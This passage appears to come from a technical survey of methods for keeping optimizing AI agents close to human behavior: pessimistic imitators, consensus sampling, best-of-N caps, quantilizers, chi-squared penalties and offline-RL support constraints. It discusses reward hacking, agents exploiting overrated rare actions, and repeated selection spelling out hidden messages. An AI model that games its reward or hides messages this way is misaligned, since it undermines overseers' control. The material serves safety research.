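| Delete the file | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask the human | – | – | 0.2 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would give deletion a probability of at least 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%, so an agent could choose deletion with certainty and have a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 3.5 nats. With the minimum, no finite KL budget allows deletion. Cohen and colleagues describe the first agent as avoiding what the human is known never to do, and the second as avoiding anything the human might never do.

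The guarantee requires the imitator to keep the true model of the human. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that it does so at every step with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ times the true model's starting weight. When the true model is kept, the lowest probability that the kept models give an action can't exceed the human's true probability of taking it, so an agent's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the human. Any policy within a given divergence limit of the imitator is therefore within the same limit of the human, and it can't take actions that the human never takes.

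This is the strongest result about exact human support for any method considered so far, because it holds even when an optimizer searches for exceptions. It does less to keep the agent within effective support, because with a budget of 10 nats the agent may still regularly do something that people do once in 22,000 occasions.

### How often it would ask

An imitator that always asked the human would satisfy the guarantee trivially, so the proof also has to limit the number of questions. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

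|A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the starting weight of the true model. A finite sum means that the probability of asking shrinks toward zero, though the questions may never stop altogether. If θ were 1/√t at step t, for instance, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda ran a small simulation in which the imitator learns to pick restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, and the imitator considers 531,441 models of how the human agent chooses them. Over 32,768 steps, it queried the human an average of 487 times per run, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. About three in eight steps involve a client who needs a recommendation, so the human had to make roughly 4% of the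 recommendations.

The theorem does little to help predict this in practice. If every model starts with equal weight, the bound for the simulation is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is large enough to allow a question at every step. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether it can be improved. They suggest starting with a period of pure observation, since the true model's weight should rise quickly if the other models' predictions often differ from its own.

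They also assume that the true model is on the list, but no program on a realistic list will match a person exactly. They leave approximate matches to later work. Choosing α also requires an estimate of the true model's starting weight, although nobody can identify that model.

The imitator would ask questions much more often when producing language. If the minimums added up to 0.95 at every token, it would interrupt the human about 25 times on a 500-token page. An agent that continued without asking would use at least 0.051 nats per token on the disagreement alone, or about 26 nats for the page, which is more than the larger budget in the Mixtral experiment.

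### Ensembles as a substitute

No one has a practical way to compute the set of plausible models for a person or a population. Cohen and colleagues say that an ensemble of several separately trained models may be a step in the right direction. But they are reluctant to endorse using one where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that its models cover all the relevant possibilities.

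*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses a minimum of this kind in language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, but with too much training the model's answers get worse. The paper's method, PEPO, splits the pairs into separate subsets, trains one version of the model on each, and favors answers that are reasonably probable under every version. On a benchmark of instructions, ordinary DPO improved for a few rounds of training and then declined, while PEPO, with only two or three versions, improved and then leveled off. At its best, Llama trained with PEPO beat the original model in 76.1% of comparisons, against 70.7% for a method that uses a chi-squared penalty.

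PEPO never asks for help. It rescales the minimums to add up to 1, which breaks the guarantee. In the file example, rescaling raises restoring a backup from 0.3 to 0.375, which is too high if the model that assigns it 0.3 is correct. The problem is worse when the models barely agree, because rescaling can turn a tiny shared probability into a near certainty. Barla and colleagues suggest that when sampling takes too many attempts, a model could reply that it does not know, but they leave this to future work. Their models also learn from preferences among answers written mostly by other language models, so agreement among them is weak evidence about people.

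*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method that does abstain. A developer has k models and believes that at least s of them are safe, but doesn't know which. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each of the k models gives that output. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. If it rejects R outputs in a row, it gives no answer. When s = 1, the method samples accepted outputs in proportion to the lowest probability that any of the models gives them.

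For any set of bad outputs, the algorithm's chance of producing one is at most R times the average chance under the s safest models. Nobody has to define the set in advance, so it could be the set of outputs that no human would write. If each of the s safest models produces such an output once in a million times and R is 10, the algorithm does so at most once in 100,000. In a test on 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a number in its pictures. The algorithm never returned one of those pictures, and abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. The test was easy because the source that hid numbers gave its own picture a probability of one.

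Kalai, Kalai and Zamir warn that even harmless language models may overlap so little on long outputs that the algorithm nearly always abstains. They expect more overlap on short or tightly specified answers. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), describes an algorithm that uses a record of failed attempts to exclude models that seem unsafe for a particular task.

These methods combine the outputs of existing models. None of them trains an agent for reward against a pessimistic imitator of humans, which is the case Theorem 1 covers. This matters because consensus sampling limits how often a bad output appears by chance, while an agent trained for reward would look for bad outputs that all the models happen to allow.

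Ordinary language models use softmax, which gives every token a positive probability. The minimum over any number of such models is therefore positive too, so the infinite penalty in the file example becomes finite. The penalty is large only if at least one model gives the behavior a very low probability. For the silent teacher, this seems unlikely beyond the first few lines, because all language models of this kind tend to give high probability to continuing a repeated pattern. Repeating the Mixtral experiment with several base models, each trained on different human text, would show how much an ensemble increases the penalty for silence.

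### What staying close to humans gives up

One objection to the whole argument is that imitation may be no more fragile than a learned reward, which also has to extend from past examples to new situations. A system that can work out what would be rewarded in a situation nobody has seen can probably also work out what normal behavior would look like there.

The reply is that people can often judge a result more easily than they can say how to reach it. They can sensibly reward an agent for winning a game of chess, arriving safely or curing malaria, even if the agent takes steps no person would have thought of.

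Both points are reasonable, but neither answers Theorem 1. An imitator can predict normal behavior almost always and still leave a one in a million chance for something else, which is good enough for prediction but not when an optimizer searches for the exception. The reply is a stronger objection to the repair, because an imitator that rules out every unfamiliar step also rules out unfamiliar ways of curing malaria. Cohen and colleagues accept this and expect their method to allow only moderately superhuman performance. An agent can beat people by consistently doing what they do only on their best days, but it can't use methods that no person would try.

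A small experiment suggests that the loss could be considerable even with a perfect model of the trusted policy. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses four simple grid-based games in which the reward the agent sees differs from the true goal. In each game, it compares a safe policy with limited skill, a policy trained on the flawed reward and a policy trained on the true reward. It then checks whether any weight on a KL penalty toward the safe policy would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. This penalty compares how often the policies visit each situation.

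| Way of choosing actions | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks & Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-Q | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure is the share of ten training runs in which a suitable penalty weight existed. In five of the eight cases, no run had one. A light penalty favored the policy that exploited the flawed reward, and a penalty heavy enough to prevent this favored the safe policy that had learned nothing new.

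## Best-of-N selection and limits on amplification

A KL budget limits an agent's average departure from an imitator, so the agent can still make a few rare outputs enormously more likely. A stricter rule requires that no output be more than C times as likely as it was under the imitator. Because probabilities add, the same cap holds for any set of outputs. With C = 100, behavior that the imitator shows once in a million times appears at most once in 10,000, regardless of the reward. Applying the rule doesn't require deciding whether a particular output is human. Best-of-N selection always satisfies the rule with C = N.

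### Why best-of-N multiplies any probability by at most N

Suppose a single draw has probability s of falling in some set of outputs, such as those no human would write. Best-of-N can return an output from that set only if at least one of the N draws falls in it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and this is at most Ns. The bound doesn't depend on the score, so it holds even if the score ranks inhuman outputs first.

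*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-N returns an output y when no two outputs have the same score. This probability is F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N, where F(y) is the chance that a random draw scores no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores lower. With N = 100 and individually rare outputs, the highest-scoring outputs become almost 100 times as likely, those at the 99th percentile of scores become about 37 times as likely, and those below roughly the 95th percentile become less likely.

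Since no probability ratio exceeds N, the KL divergence from the original model is at most ln N. The standard bound is slightly lower:

KL(best-of-N ‖ model) ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 1,000, the formula gives 5.9 nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is an upper bound, though many earlier papers had treated it as exact. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is accurate when every output is so rare that the N draws are unlikely to include duplicates, as with most long texts.

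The cap is much stricter than a KL limit of the same size. Under a KL limit of 5.9 nats, an agent trained for reward could take a one-in-a-billion action about 31% of the time, while best-of-1,000 would take it at most once in a million. The silent teacher, at a base rate of one in 485 million, could fit within a limit of 20 nats, but best-of-1,000 would produce it in at most one conversation in 485,000. The correct factors of the 600-digit number have a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, so no feasible number of draws would produce them.

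However, the cap applies to one round of selection, and the caps of repeated rounds multiply. An agent that picks the better of two draws at each of 50 steps can make a particular trajectory 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as likely. A series of choices between ordinary words could spell out a hidden message in this way. Training on selected outputs has a similar effect. The developers of Llama 2 trained the model further on best-of-N outputs. If a model learned to reproduce best-of-100 perfectly, running best-of-100 on it again would raise the cap from 100 to 10,000.

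Increasing an already large N also adds little by one common measure, how often the best-of-N output scores higher than a single random draw. Beirami and colleagues show that this rate is at most N/(N + 1). Going from N = 99 to N = 999 raises that limit from 99% to 99.9%, while the cap on inhuman outputs grows about tenfold.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, published in 2016, applies a cap directly. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. MIRI, the research institute that employed Taylor, announced the work in *New paper* (2015), which suggests that the base distribution could weight actions by how likely a human is to take them.

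Suppose people choose among four plans, and the utility function badly overrates the last one, which is harmful.

| Plan | Utility score | People | Maximizer | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| B | 2 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 34.3% |
| C | 3 | 9% | 0% | 90% | 55.6% |
| D | 100 | 1% | 100% | 10% | 9.6% |

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps a tenth of the base distribution's probability and scales it up by ten. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected value of any nonnegative harm is at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution. As with consensus sampling, nobody has to specify the harm in advance.

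A quantilizer also gets the most expected utility of any policy with this property. Suppose a policy must keep its expected harm to at most 1/q times the base's for every possible definition of harm. For each action, one of those definitions counts only that action as harmful, so the policy can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base. The policy then gets the most expected utility by raising the best actions to this limit until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

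A bound on harm is less useful when ordinary behavior includes large harms that large benefits offset. If one tenth of actions each do 1,000 units of hidden damage and another tenth each do 1,000 units of hidden good, people break even on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might choose only the damaging tenth. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that the quantilizer has a useful guarantee when there is a limit on how far an action's stated reward can fall below its true reward. Without a limit on the hidden part of the reward, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

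Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to keep moving. The quantilizers learned to copy the highest-scoring human recordings. In all three games, they achieved more of the real aim than agents trained on the flawed reward, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game that met the conditions of the guarantee. One possible reason is that a quantilizer in practice has only a sample of human behavior, and the top 1% of 380 pinball recordings is about four games.

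### When the base distribution is an imitation

For human support, the weak point is the phrase "base distribution". The guarantee compares the selected output with whatever supplied the draws, which is normally a model. Suppose people take a harmful action once in a million cases, but the imitative model gives it a probability of one in 10,000. With N = 1,000, the bounds are:

| Source of the draws | Probability per draw | Bound after selection |
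|---|---|---|
| People | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Imitative model | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

If the score ranks the harmful action first, the model's actual probability of selecting it is 0.095, close to its bound of 0.1. Imitation error made the action 100 times too likely before selection, and selection preserved that error in full. Reducing N to 10 would bring the model's bound back to 0.001, but choosing that N requires knowing the size of the error. If people never take the action, the bound for people is zero, but the model's is still 0.1.

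The cap on amplification is useful in practice because a model's own rates are much easier to measure than human ones. If three million draws contain no output of some recognizable kind, its rate is below one in a million with 95% confidence, and best-of-1,000 will return one at most 0.1% of the time. A small N can also limit the effect of errors in a membership test. If the test wrongly accepts one random output in 10,000, a set of 100 candidates will include a wrongly accepted output at most 1% of the time, so any claim about a test's safety should state the number of candidates.

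### Coverage and the chi-squared penalty

Reward training doesn't choose from a fixed number of draws, so it has no automatic cap. A penalty based on coverage can supply one. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C(π) = E[π(y)/π_ref(y)], averaged over outputs y from π

where π_ref is the reference model. A low value means that the reference model covers the policy well, and a policy identical to the reference has a value of 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it reacts much less to extreme values. For the agent that takes a one-in-a-million action one time in 20, at a KL divergence of about half a nat, the coverage coefficient is about 2,500. If the action is a thousand times rarer, the KL divergence rises only to 0.84 nats, while the coefficient rises to 2.5 million.

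*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that KL penalties are too weak for this reason and proposes adding a chi-squared penalty, which equals (C(π) − 1)/2. Suppose a reward model has a mean squared error of ε² on the reference model's outputs. Its average error on the policy's outputs equals the average, over the reference model's outputs, of the error times the probability ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε√C. With ε = 0.01, the average error is at most 0.02 when C is 4, but may be as large as 0.5 when C is 2,500. Limiting C therefore limits how far a policy can shift toward outputs on which nobody has checked the reward model.

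The same inequality applies to human support. If the reference model produces inhuman outputs with probability s, the policy produces them with probability at most √(Cs). For s of one in a million and C = 100, this bound is 1%. Capping every ratio at 100 would lower the bound to 0.01%, so limiting the average ratio protects less than limiting each one.

In practice, the penalty also limits individual ratios. A KL penalty of weight β multiplies the probability of an output with reward r by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). A pure chi-squared penalty multiplies it by (r − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, with λ chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the largest possible factor is about 485 million with KL and 21 with chi-squared. Suppose one inhuman output has a probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, and everything else has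 a reward of 0. The KL policy produces the inhuman output 99.8% of the time, and the chi-squared policy produces it about 0.002% of the time.

Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method that changes one line of DPO. They prove that, with n preference pairs, the trained policy's true reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy alone. With enough data, the trained policy therefore can't be much worse than the reference model. Ordinary DPO lacks this guarantee because its bound depends on the worst-covered policy that training could have chosen.

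Their example has one common, decent action with a probability of one half and two rare actions that, by chance, don't appear in the data. The reward model wrongly ranks one of the rare actions highest. With n = 10,000, each rare action has a probability of one in 20,000. At β = 0.05, the DPO policy takes the overrated action 69% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for the policy with the added chi-squared penalty. A heavier KL penalty would prevent DPO's failure here, but the paper gives a more elaborate example in which no KL weight works.

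### Separating the number of draws from the size of the cap

Increasing N in best-of-N makes the draws more likely to include a good output, but it also increases how much the selection can amplify an error. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss of true reward by two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The second is about ε√N, which follows from the previous inequality because the coverage coefficient of best-of-N is at most N. The loss can therefore fall at first and then grow, and the paper constructs cases in which it does grow.

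Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, applies the chi-squared policy without training the model:

1. Draw N outputs, score them, and find the λ for which the weights (score − λ)/β, with negative values set to zero, average 1.
2. Consider the outputs one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Return the first output accepted.

For scores between 0 and 1, the cap is now about 1/β however many outputs the system draws, because more computation gives a better approximation of the same cautious policy.

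They compared the two methods on mathematics and science questions, using four reward models and N = 8,192. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single answer from the small model Phi-3-Mini, with pessimism first and best-of-N second.

| Questions | OASST | Gemma | Llama | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
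| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Pessimism has the higher average in eight of the twelve cells, but the reported error ranges overlap in all except GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model. The setup also favors pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each case and left N fixed. They suspect the gap is small because these questions have right or wrong answers, and their theory predicts that best-of-N does well on such questions. The experiment supports using a cap when the reward model is poor, but it doesn't measure whether the selected answers were more humanlike.

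The best selection method also depends on the goal. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that earlier alternatives to best-of-N are suboptimal when the goal is to win pairwise comparisons. Best-of-N can still select responses that score well only because of errors in the reward, so they propose a variant that provably avoids this.

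### When the cap is too conservative

A cap limits excellent rare outputs as much as bad ones. If the one-in-a-million output in the earlier example had been a brilliant proof, the chi-squared policy would have produced it only 0.002% of the time. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) make this objection to inference-time pessimism and argue that the right amount of caution depends on how the scores are distributed for each prompt.

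The analysis favors the chi-squared penalty when many candidates score near the maximum (termed a heavy tail), because aggressive selection then gains little and amplifies the reward model's errors. It favors the KL penalty when high scores are very rare (a light tail), because linear weights barely separate the few outstanding candidates from the rest.

Their method estimates the tail from the highest √N scores and uses the result to set a parameter α between 1 and 2. Each candidate with score r then gets a weight of [1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)), where λ now sets the strength of the penalty. At α = 1 this becomes the KL rule, and at α = 2 the weights are linear in the score, as with chi-squared. For λ = 0.05, a candidate with a score of 1 gets 485 million times the weight of one with a score of 0 at α = 1, 121 times at α = 1.5 and 21 times at α = 2. (The system still returns one of N draws,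 so the cap of N also applies.)

In tests with up to 1,024 draws, best-of-N eventually lost accuracy even as its scores kept rising, and inference-time pessimism stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher accuracy than pessimism and did not decline. Hsu and colleagues caution that the tail estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 draws and that their formula for α is a heuristic.

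A more basic limit for human support is that the adaptation uses only the scores, so it treats a rare brilliant answer and a rare inhuman one the same if their scores are equal. Telling them apart requires more information about the output. The predictor-error penalty is meant to provide some of that information by lowering the reward of answers with unfamiliar features. Yu and colleagues contrast this approach with methods that regularize only the distribution.

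### No verdict on a single output

A cap limits how often a process produces non-human outputs, but it is not grounds for labeling a particular output non-human or rejecting it. The limit depends on how the system drew and selected the plan, so no one can apply it to a finished plan from an unknown source. An auditor would have to check the sampling procedure, including any earlier rounds of selection or training, instead of the plan.

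The cap also limits only the probability of an action, not the size of its effects. MIRI considers an agent that meets its goal by building an unrestricted maximizer. If the base distribution gives that action a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 takes it with probability at most one in 1,000, but the cap doesn't limit what the maximizer does once it is built.

Relaxing the cap to allow for discovery relaxes it for every output. If a new treatment for malaria has a probability of one in a billion, best-of-1,000 has at most a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. A good chance of finding it takes about a billion draws, which could also make any equally rare inhuman plan a billion times as likely.

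## Support constraints in offline reinforcement learning

Best-of-N and quantilizers limit how much more likely an agent is to take an action than it would be under the distribution it draws from. A support constraint instead lets the agent take an action with any frequency, provided that the demonstrators take it with at least some small probability. Researchers developed the idea for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of situations, actions and rewards and can't try anything new. The behavior policy is whatever produced the record. It can be a group of people, but in most of the experiments below it is another trained agent.

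### How maximizing picks out overestimated actions

Many of these agents learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. Q-learning trains the estimate toward the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next situation and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The maximum covers every action a′, including those the record lacks in s′, whose values are extrapolations.

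Suppose 100 actions are each worth exactly 10. Two of them appear in the record, so their values are known, and the estimates for the other 98 have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. These estimates are right on average, but the highest will be about 12.5 and will almost certainly belong to an action missing from the record. That value then enters the target for the previous situation. If every step adds an error of 2.5 and γ is 0.99, the overestimate can grow to about 250.

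An agent that can act in its environment will try an action it overrates, get a disappointing reward and correct its estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, point out that an offline agent never gets this correction. They trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same data, which one of the agents collected by controlling a simulated one-legged robot. The agent that hadn't collected the data did much worse in every trial. Another agent, trained on a million steps of expert behavior, soon came to prefer actions the expert had not taken and failed to learn the task.

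Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) found in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* that adding more expert data did not help, but ordinary algorithms often did well on records of random actions, which include every kind of action. This suggests that the failures come more from missing actions than from too little data.

### Matching the demonstrators or staying within their support

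An agent that matches the demonstrators' distribution avoids unfamiliar actions but repeats the demonstrators' mistakes as often as they make them. Kumar and colleagues instead require only that π(a|s) = 0 whenever β(a|s) < ε, where π is the agent's policy and β is the behavior policy. The agent can choose freely among the other actions.

Suppose demonstrators take the best action 5% of the time. A support constraint with ε = 0.01 lets the agent take it every time. That policy's KL divergence from the demonstrators is ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, per decision. A KL limit of half a nat per decision would let the agent take the best action at most about 38% of the time.

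Zhang, So and colleagues (2026), in *ReFORM*, prove that policies within the support can have an arbitrarily large KL divergence, so a KL limit is stricter than a support constraint. They also show that a limit on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, does not enforce the support constraint, because an agent can act slightly outside the support however small the limit is.

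Support constraints allow a policy to repeat rare actions, which is a weakness for estimating human behavior. As with next-word cutoffs, every step can pass even though no one would produce the whole sequence. For example, at 100 decisions in a row, a policy could choose an action that people take only 5% of the time.

Choosing ε involves a tradeoff, which Kumar and colleagues express as a bound on the agent's final error. A lower ε lets the agent reach situations that the record barely covers, where its value estimates are poor, but a higher ε can exclude the best action, as a threshold of 0.1 would here.

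### Telling a rare action from a modeling error

Since nobody knows the behavior policy exactly, the threshold usually applies to a model fitted to the recorded data. The threshold must separate the action with 5% probability from actions whose probability under the model comes only from smoothing.

An unsuitable model can make this impossible. Suppose drivers pass an obstacle on the left 95% of the time, steering near −1, and on the right 5% of the time, steering near +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value. None steers straight ahead, at 0, which would hit the obstacle. A single bell curve fitted to these actions has a mean of −0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. Its density at 0 is about 1,100 times its density at +1, so any density threshold that accepts passing on the right also accepts hitting the obstacle.

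A model with two peaks would rank these actions correctly but could still assign some probability to the crash. If it gave the right turn 4% and the crash 0.5%, a threshold of 1% would separate them. But if drivers passed on the right only once in 1,000 times, the same 0.5% would make the crash look more human than the turn. The error may also be undetectable from the recorded data. In 20 visits to the same situation, the 5% action has a 36% chance of never appearing, and in continuous environments the exact situation may never recur.

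### BCQ, BEAR and SPOT

Three methods from 2018 to 2022 show the main ways of estimating the support.

Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ, draws n candidate actions from a variational autoencoder, a network trained to turn random noise into actions like those in the record. It adjusts each candidate slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. With n = 1 and no adjustment, BCQ just imitates the record. Increasing n works like lowering a threshold on an action's probability. An action with a probability of 5% appears among 10 candidates 40% of the time and among 100 candidates 99% of the time. For a modeling error with a probability of 0.1%, the figures are 1% and 10%.

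In one test, the demonstrator was an expert whose actions were random 30% of the time and noisy otherwise. BCQ clearly outperformed this demonstrator, while plain imitation and ordinary deep reinforcement learning both did poorly. But on other data, Kumar and colleagues found BCQ often performed about as well as plain imitation. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that when all the data came from a single behavior policy, the existing offline algorithms failed to beat that policy.

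BEAR, a method by Kumar and colleagues, compares sampled actions, so it doesn't need their probabilities. It draws a few actions each from the agent and the behavior policy, then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is low when actions are about as similar across the two groups as within them. Kumar and colleagues argue that with few samples, MMD mainly reflects the range of actions and not their frequencies. They limited MMD to 0.05 and found that four or five samples worked slightly better than ten. On data from a partly trained agent, BEAR consistently outperformed BCQ, and the MMD limit worked better than a KL limit.

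Even so, MMD only roughly measures support. If the similarity score is 1 for identical actions and 0 for clearly different ones, the squared MMD is about 1.8 between demonstrators whose best action makes up 5% of their actions and an agent that always takes that action. BEAR's limit would therefore forbid the agent's policy, which a support constraint is meant to allow, unless the best action closely resembled the common ones.

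*Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced SPOT, which uses an explicit density. SPOT estimates log β(a|s) with a variational autoencoder and trains the agent to maximize Q(s, a) + λ log β(a|s), where λ sets the strength of the constraint. Ideally, the density would stay above a threshold in every situation, but a separate constraint for each situation would be too many to enforce, so SPOT constrains only the average log-density. An agent with an average log-density of −3 could have −1 in 98% of situations and −101 in the other 2%, where it would take actions that the demonstrators would practically never take.

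Replacing the autoencoder with a bell curve made SPOT worse, especially on data that mixed two behavior policies, as expected from the obstacle example. On nine simulated walking and running tasks, SPOT's scores totaled 773, compared with 467 for plain imitation and 699 for the best earlier method. In AntMaze, a harder benchmark, a four-legged robot must reach a goal by combining pieces of recorded walks that were heading elsewhere. The table shows average scores out of 100 for two datasets at each maze size.

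| Method | Small maze | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 45.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| BCQ | 67.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| BEAR | 67.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| SPOT | 67.1 | 76.9 | 35.8 |
| IQL | 77.6 | 74.6 | 44.0 |

The BCQ and BEAR scores come from an earlier version of the data, so the comparison with them is only approximate. IQL, which has the highest total, never evaluates an action outside the record and so doesn't need to estimate the support. SPOT also used information from outside the record, because its developers chose λ by running the trained agents in the real task. A developer estimating the support of human behavior can't check a threshold this way.

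### Where the method stands in 2025 and 2026

*Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls overestimated values for actions outside the support the main challenge of offline learning. *LASER* (October 2026) warns that distance penalties may either fail to prevent unfamiliar actions or restrict the agent too much. Newer methods often replace the autoencoder with a more flexible generative model or avoid modeling the behavior policy. BCQ's approach of drawing candidate actions and keeping the highest-valued one is still in use. *VGAS* (2026), a method for adapting robot models that take images and instructions as input, cites BCQ as the standard example.

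Another approach keeps the training objective from depending on how often demonstrators chose each action. According to *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026), the InAC algorithm divides the weight of each recorded action by the action's estimated probability. An action taken 5% of the time has its weight multiplied by 20 at each occurrence, which offsets its rarity.

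ReFORM builds the constraint into the agent's design. One network learns to turn noise drawn from inside a ball into actions like the recorded ones. A second network learns which noise leads to high value. It can't choose noise outside the ball, so the agent can only take actions that the first network could have produced. A version with unbounded noise learned nothing. On 40 simulated tasks, ReFORM with one fixed set of settings did better overall than rival methods with hand-tuned settings.

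This guarantee covers the support of the fitted model, and Zhang, So and colleagues acknowledge that the agent inherits the model's errors. In the obstacle example, the network's output changes continuously with the noise, so if it can steer both left and right, some noise inside the ball must make it steer straight ahead into the obstacle. Random sampling might almost never produce such noise, but the second network can output it every time if the value function overrates the crash.

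In *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) accept any action within a certain distance of a recorded one, which avoids fitting a behavior model. They report leading results on standard benchmarks. The permitted distance is larger around recorded actions that turned out badly, to give the agent room to improve. That makes sense for performance, but how well an action turned out is weak evidence of whether a person would take a slightly different one.

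### False confidence away from the demonstrations

Thresholds and KL penalties both depend on what the fitted model predicts in situations that the demonstrations do not cover. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) found that common models become more confident in these situations, when they should become less confident. The paper studied agents that learn from demonstrations and then continue to practice, with a KL penalty toward a model of the demonstrator. That model was a neural network that predicted a bell curve over actions. The curve's variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero elsewhere.

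If the agent and the model have the same variance σ² and their average actions differ by d, the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²). With d = 0.5, it is 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. The penalty therefore pulls the agent hardest toward the model's average action where that action has the least support from data. To test this, Rudner and colleagues fixed a model's average actions, which achieved 60% of the best possible performance, and changed only its variance. Smaller variances produced very large penalties and unstable training, and returns stagnated or collapsed.

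They fixed this with a Gaussian process, a non-parametric model that makes predictions by comparing a new situation with the recorded ones and becomes uncertain when none is similar. In a door-opening task with a simulated hand and 25 demonstrations, they compared models that had the same average actions and differed only in how they estimated variance. The agent succeeded almost 100% of the time with the Gaussian process and at most 20% with the neural-network alternatives, which included an ensemble. These alternatives already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, so setting a minimum was not enough. The Gaussian process slowed training moderately for small datasets, with time per round rising from 12 to 16 seconds for 1,000 recorded steps and from 12 to 47 seconds for 15,000.

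If a falsely confident model were used to test support, it would reject almost everything a person might do in a new situation. Bayesian imitators make the opposite error and give inhuman actions too much probability in such situations. The Gaussian process also weakens the penalty in new situations, which helps exploration but leaves the agent almost unconstrained. If the agent is meant to keep to human behavior, high uncertainty is a reason for it to stop or ask a person.

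### From motor commands to language

Support is easier to estimate for robots because an action is a short list of numbers and nearby actions usually have similar effects. Mao and colleagues prove that neighborhoods of radius ε around recorded actions approximate the support in one situation if the number of samples is at least proportional to (2/ε)^d, where d is the number of components in an action. With ε = 0.2, this factor is 1,000 for a robot with three motors, a million for one with six and 10²⁸ for a hand with 28 joints. Direct coverage therefore soon becomes impossible as the number of components grows, and estimates have to rely on the model's assumptions.

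With GPT-2's vocabulary, a 500-token page has more than 10²³⁵⁰ possible versions, and similar versions can have very different effects, for example when they differ by one digit of an account number. Methods for language agents therefore usually define support token by token or don't define it explicitly. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) describes an agent that learns by imitating recorded sentences, giving more weight to those with better outcomes. This makes the agent less likely to produce unfamiliar sentences but provides no rule for rejecting one.

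In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a reward model that also predicts the next token in its own training data. They treat any token with a predicted probability below 0.0001 as unsupported, and assign it the lowest possible value when training the agent. Unlike a chi-squared penalty, this rule does not penalize the agent for making supported answers much more likely.

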